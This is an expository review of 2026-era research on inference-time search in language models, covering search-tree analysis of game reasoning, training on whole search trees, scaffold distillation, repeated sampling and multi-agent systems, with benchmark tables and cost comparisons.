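A reply can contain a search that has little effect on the answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, looked for this in four-in-a-row, where two players take turns placing pieces on a 4 × 9 grid. They ran a tournament of 27 models in which each pair played four games. They analyzed 9,696 reasoning traces from the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, since some companies release only summaries.

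GPT-5 converted each piece of the model's reasoning into a tree. The first level holds the moves the model considered for itself, the second holds the opponent's possible replies, and so on. To check the method, a person built trees by hand for 140 examples. GPT-5's trees averaged 0.956 in similarity to the handmade ones, where 1 means identical, and 75% matched exactly.

Models that built larger trees won more often, even within one model family. The clearest evidence that the extra reasoning caused the wins comes from GPT-OSS-120B, which built larger trees and won more at high effort than at medium effort, with the same weights. However, the effort setting lengthens all of the reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of branching.

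Considering more first moves predicted a higher win rate, but after the researchers accounted for the number of first moves, looking further ahead did not. The models' average maximum depth was 1.8 moves. An earlier study estimated a depth of four to six moves for human players, although it inferred this from the moves they played.

The researchers then compared two rules for predicting which move a model would choose. The short-sighted rule scores the board immediately after each candidate move. The full-tree rule follows the lines of play in the tree and assumes that each side picks its best option. Suppose move A scores 3 at first but the opponent's best reply lowers its score to −2, while move B scores 1 and falls to 0. The short-sighted rule predicts that the model will choose A, and the full-tree rule predicts B.

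The short-sighted rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. When the rules disagreed and one of them was right, the short-sighted rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times.

An experiment on three of the models led to the same conclusion. Chen, Li and colleagues deleted the final decision and all the reasoning about the chosen move, then had each model continue from what was left. The models changed their moves in 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences reduced the rate to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper analysis as well lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

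The deeper analysis may still have mattered earlier. If the model looked several moves ahead and then wrote that a move was safe, a restored paragraph could still contain that verdict. The study also covers only one game. But if the finding holds elsewhere, an outside program could help by carrying the results of deep positions back to the first move, which these models did not do. Monte Carlo tree search does this after every simulation.

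### Training on whole trees

In *TSLM*, Kim, Doo and Seo (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on complete search trees, including the failed branches. At each step, the model lists several possible next steps and marks each one as worth extending, a dead end or a solution. Its context contains the steps that led to the current state and the alternatives it has just listed, but nothing from unrelated branches.

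The table compares TSLM with two other versions of the same base model, one trained only on correct solutions and the other on whole searches written out as a single text. ToT ran on the first version.

| Task | Correct solutions only | ToT, any of 100 answers correct | Search as one text | TSLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 17.0% | 32.0% | 47.0% | 100% |
| Grid navigation, up to 10 × 10 | 78.2% | 95.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
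| Grid navigation, up to 20 × 20 | 33.0% | 42.7% | 81.1% | 91.5% |
| GSM8K | 55.8% | 62.3% | 55.9% | 61.6% |

The training grids were no larger than 10 × 10. On larger ones, ToT fell from 95.0% to 42.7%, while TSLM kept 91.5%, even though ToT got credit if any of its first 100 finished branches was correct and TSLM had to be right with one answer. (The paper's conclusion gives 76.5% and 26% for larger grids, without explaining the difference.)

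This comparison of internal and external search is confounded because ToT's generator never saw a dead end during training. Training on searches written as one text reached 81.1%, which accounts for 38 of TSLM's 49 points over ToT. The tree format accounts for the other roughly ten points.

TSLM also still uses an outside program as its controller, which puts each promising step in a separate text and has the model extend it. Training improved only the generator and the evaluator. Checking more branches still helped after training. On GSM8K, the share of problems with a correct answer in at least one checked branch rose from 61.3% with one branch to 67.2% with many. It reached 71.1% when the model listed ten steps at a time instead of five.

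Training on failures also helped TSLM stop when a puzzle had no solution. Given 100 unsolvable Game of 24 puzzles, it stopped without an answer on 97, while the other trained models almost always gave an invalid answer. Kim and colleagues tested only models with 7B to 8B parameters, so the results don't show whether larger models learn this kind of search better.

### Copying an outside search into a model

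One way to test whether training absorbs search is to record what a search program does and train a model to reproduce it. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, began by doing this with tiny models of about 0.7M parameters, on Sokoban and on writing correctly nested brackets. A model of the same size as the one inside the search program never matched the program's accuracy, regardless of how much data or training it received. Larger models, of up to 11.5M parameters, matched it and eventually did better.

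The same pattern appeared with Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics, with its reasoning mode off. The outside program arranged calls to the model in a tree. In each bottom call, the model wrote a solution, and in each higher call, it read the solutions from the calls below and wrote a new one. A single answer was correct about 31% of the time, and a tree of 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 calls raised this to 43.6%. After training on records of such trees, the same model leveled off near 36% without the program. Adjusting more of its weights in training added only 2.2 points, but moving to a 4B model closed the gap. Some of that improvement is probably because the 4B model is better at mathematics.

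Gai and colleagues also prove that some searches can't fit into a short reply. Their example is deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. For a network of N points, a program can solve this by keeping a list of the points it has reached and asking a model at most N² times whether one point links to another, which the model can answer with just a lookup.

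A model without the program has to find the path itself. Suppose its chain of thought grows only with the logarithm of the input length n. If the chain has log₂(n + 1) symbols and each symbol has two possible values, an input of length 1,000 allows about 1,000 different chains. A shallow circuit can check that many at once, so the chain adds no real power to a model with a fixed number of layers. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, shallow circuits can't solve the path problem for every network, so the model can't either.

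Real reasoning models write much longer chains, so this proof doesn't apply to them. The experiments suggest that length helps. On arithmetic problems with 20 steps, a model trained to write only the first few steps did far worse than the same model inside a search program with a perfect checker. A model trained to write 19 or 20 steps did as well as the search program.

Training can therefore teach a model to do the search itself if the model is large enough or writes enough. But a developer could also put the larger model inside the search program. Gai and colleagues tested whether the program still helps in that case, using QED-Nano, a 4B model trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs. A tree of 40 calls gave a clear gain, but no tree of up to seven calls did. The 300 test problems came from the model's training set, which may have left less for a small search to add.

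### Repeated calls to reasoning models

In 2025, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft published a broader comparison, *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*. They tested four conventional models and five reasoning models on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, planning and navigation. The table shows some of the results for two of these, 3SAT and GPQA Diamond. In 3SAT, the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. GPQA Diamond is the set of graduate-level science questions used in earlier experiments.

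| Model | 3SAT, one try → any of five | GPQA, one try → any of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.0% → 35.1% | 48.1% → 74.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23.6% → 43.1% | 47.7% → 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.3% → 95.2% | 73.0% → 85.4% |
| o1 | 88.9% → 98.4% | 76.7% → 90.4% |
| o3-mini | 96.1% → 99.9% | 77.7% → 87.4% |

On GPQA, GPT-4o's score with five tries came within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's score with one. The researchers took this to suggest that a conventional model with a good way of choosing answers could nearly match a reasoning model. But the questions have four options, so five random guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). The 3SAT results are more informative because lucky guesses are less likely. On that test, GPT-4o and the 405B Llama model with five tries scored far below every reasoning model with one.

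The reasoning models also did better with repeated tries. On 3SAT, five tries removed 86% of o1's errors but only 25% of GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o's score rose by more points. A real system could achieve these gains because a simple program can check a 3SAT answer, but there is no such checker for GPQA.

With up to 256 calls, GPT-4o's coverage on easy route-planning problems rose from 42% to 95%, close to o1's, but it barely improved on hard ones. For o1, a series of attempts with feedback worked better than independent attempts, but the feedback came from a critic that had seen the correct answer. All these models are now well behind the best.

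### The same search around weaker and stronger models

More recently, *PoTRE* (Kankariya and Arık, 2026) tested the same search system with three of Google's Gemini models. The system ran four agents on each problem. One debated its answer with a critic, one made a plan and carried it out, one generated eight candidates and picked the best, and one wrote a single chain of thought. The same model then chose or combined their answers. The table shows results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions.

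| Model | One chain | Best vote (8 or 16 samples) | Four agents | At least one agent correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.8% | 39.1% | 39.8% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.0% | 40.2% | 44.0% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7% | 46.2% | 49.9% | 56.0% |

The strongest model gained 9.2 points over a single chain and the weakest gained 5.0. Compared with the best vote, the agents added almost nothing for Flash and nearly four points for each Pro model. Better judgment explains much of the difference, since coverage rose by 13 to 15 points for all three models, but Flash turned only 38% of that rise into accuracy, compared with 60% for 3.1 Pro.

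On ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 visual puzzles, the agents helped Flash, the weaker model, more than 3.1 Pro. Kankariya and Arık report a gain of 19 points for both models, but their baseline prompt lowered the models' single-answer scores. Compared with plain chain of thought, the agents raised the number of puzzles solved from 28 to 46 for Flash and from 89 to 94 for 3.1 Pro. With 3.1 Pro, a vote over 16 samples solved 96.

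In *LLMZero* (2026), search beat standard training only when a strong enough language model guided it. The program searches for good ways to train another model by reinforcement learning. The language model proposes training settings and stops unpromising runs, and the score is the trained model's accuracy. Standard training without search scored 44.0%. With the same search program, the score was 39.5% using Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, 55.5% using Sonnet 4.6 and 61.5% using Opus 4.8.

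Google and Anthropic have not published the sizes of these models. *Efficient and Trainable Language Model Test-Time Scaling via Local Branch Routing* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses models of two known sizes, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In its method, the model samples three candidates for each next token and processes all of them. A small trained network then compares the model's internal states after each candidate and keeps one candidate. The deeper version looks two tokens ahead. The scores are single-answer averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

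| Model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Branching, one token ahead | Branching, two tokens ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 30.5% | 37.0% | 37.5% |
| 7B | 37.7% | 46.1% | 49.2% |

The larger model gained more, both in points and proportionally, and benefited more from looking further ahead. Branching takes more compute per token, since the model processes about three candidates for every token it keeps, or nine in the deeper version. Replies were limited to 4,096 tokens, which is short for reasoning models, so the gains might differ with a higher limit. Yin and colleagues point out that such a short lookahead can't replace a search over whole solutions.

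### What the program adds to a strong model

Reasoning models still gain from extra attempts, but stronger models don't always gain more. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), which tested models choosing strategies in a simulated market, suggests that an outside program helps when it supplies something the model lacks and can use. A reasoning model performed worse when outside steps repeated its own deliberation, but better when a step organized that deliberation. The organizing step hurt the weaker GPT-4.1-mini on all eight questions.

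Improvements at inference time often come from something other than search. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write programs to help weaker ones answer questions about what other people believe. The best program raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 49% to 91%, while the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash gained less. Most of the improvement came from moving work into ordinary code and enforcing answer formats, and little came from drawing more samples. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. According to R&D World, that run used an adapter that keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next, which improves the model's memory but involves no branching.

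The gain from inference-time search can depend on what other tools the model has. When Kankariya and Arık let the agents use Google Search, the score of a single chain by Gemini 3.1 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 40.7% to 55.4%. All four agents together reached 58.4%, so their advantage over one chain shrank from 9.2 points to 3.0.

The four agents use about 15 times as many tokens as one chain. With Google Search, running them on 2,158 questions cost $2,056 with Flash and $5,616 with 3.1 Pro. Dividing the second figure by 15 suggests that a single chain by 3.1 Pro would cost roughly $370, several times less than Flash with all four agents. The single chain by 3.1 Pro was also more accurate, scoring 55.4% on the full set of questions, compared with 53.5% for Flash with all four agents.

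A buyer can also get more search inside the model by raising its effort setting, but the number of tokens this uses varies widely between models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort wrote about 27,000 tokens per task, compared with 78,000 for Claude Fable 5.1 at the same score. When an outside program calls the model repeatedly, the tokens from each call add up. Wei and colleagues warn in their survey that this is especially wasteful with strong models, which often reason at length about simple questions.
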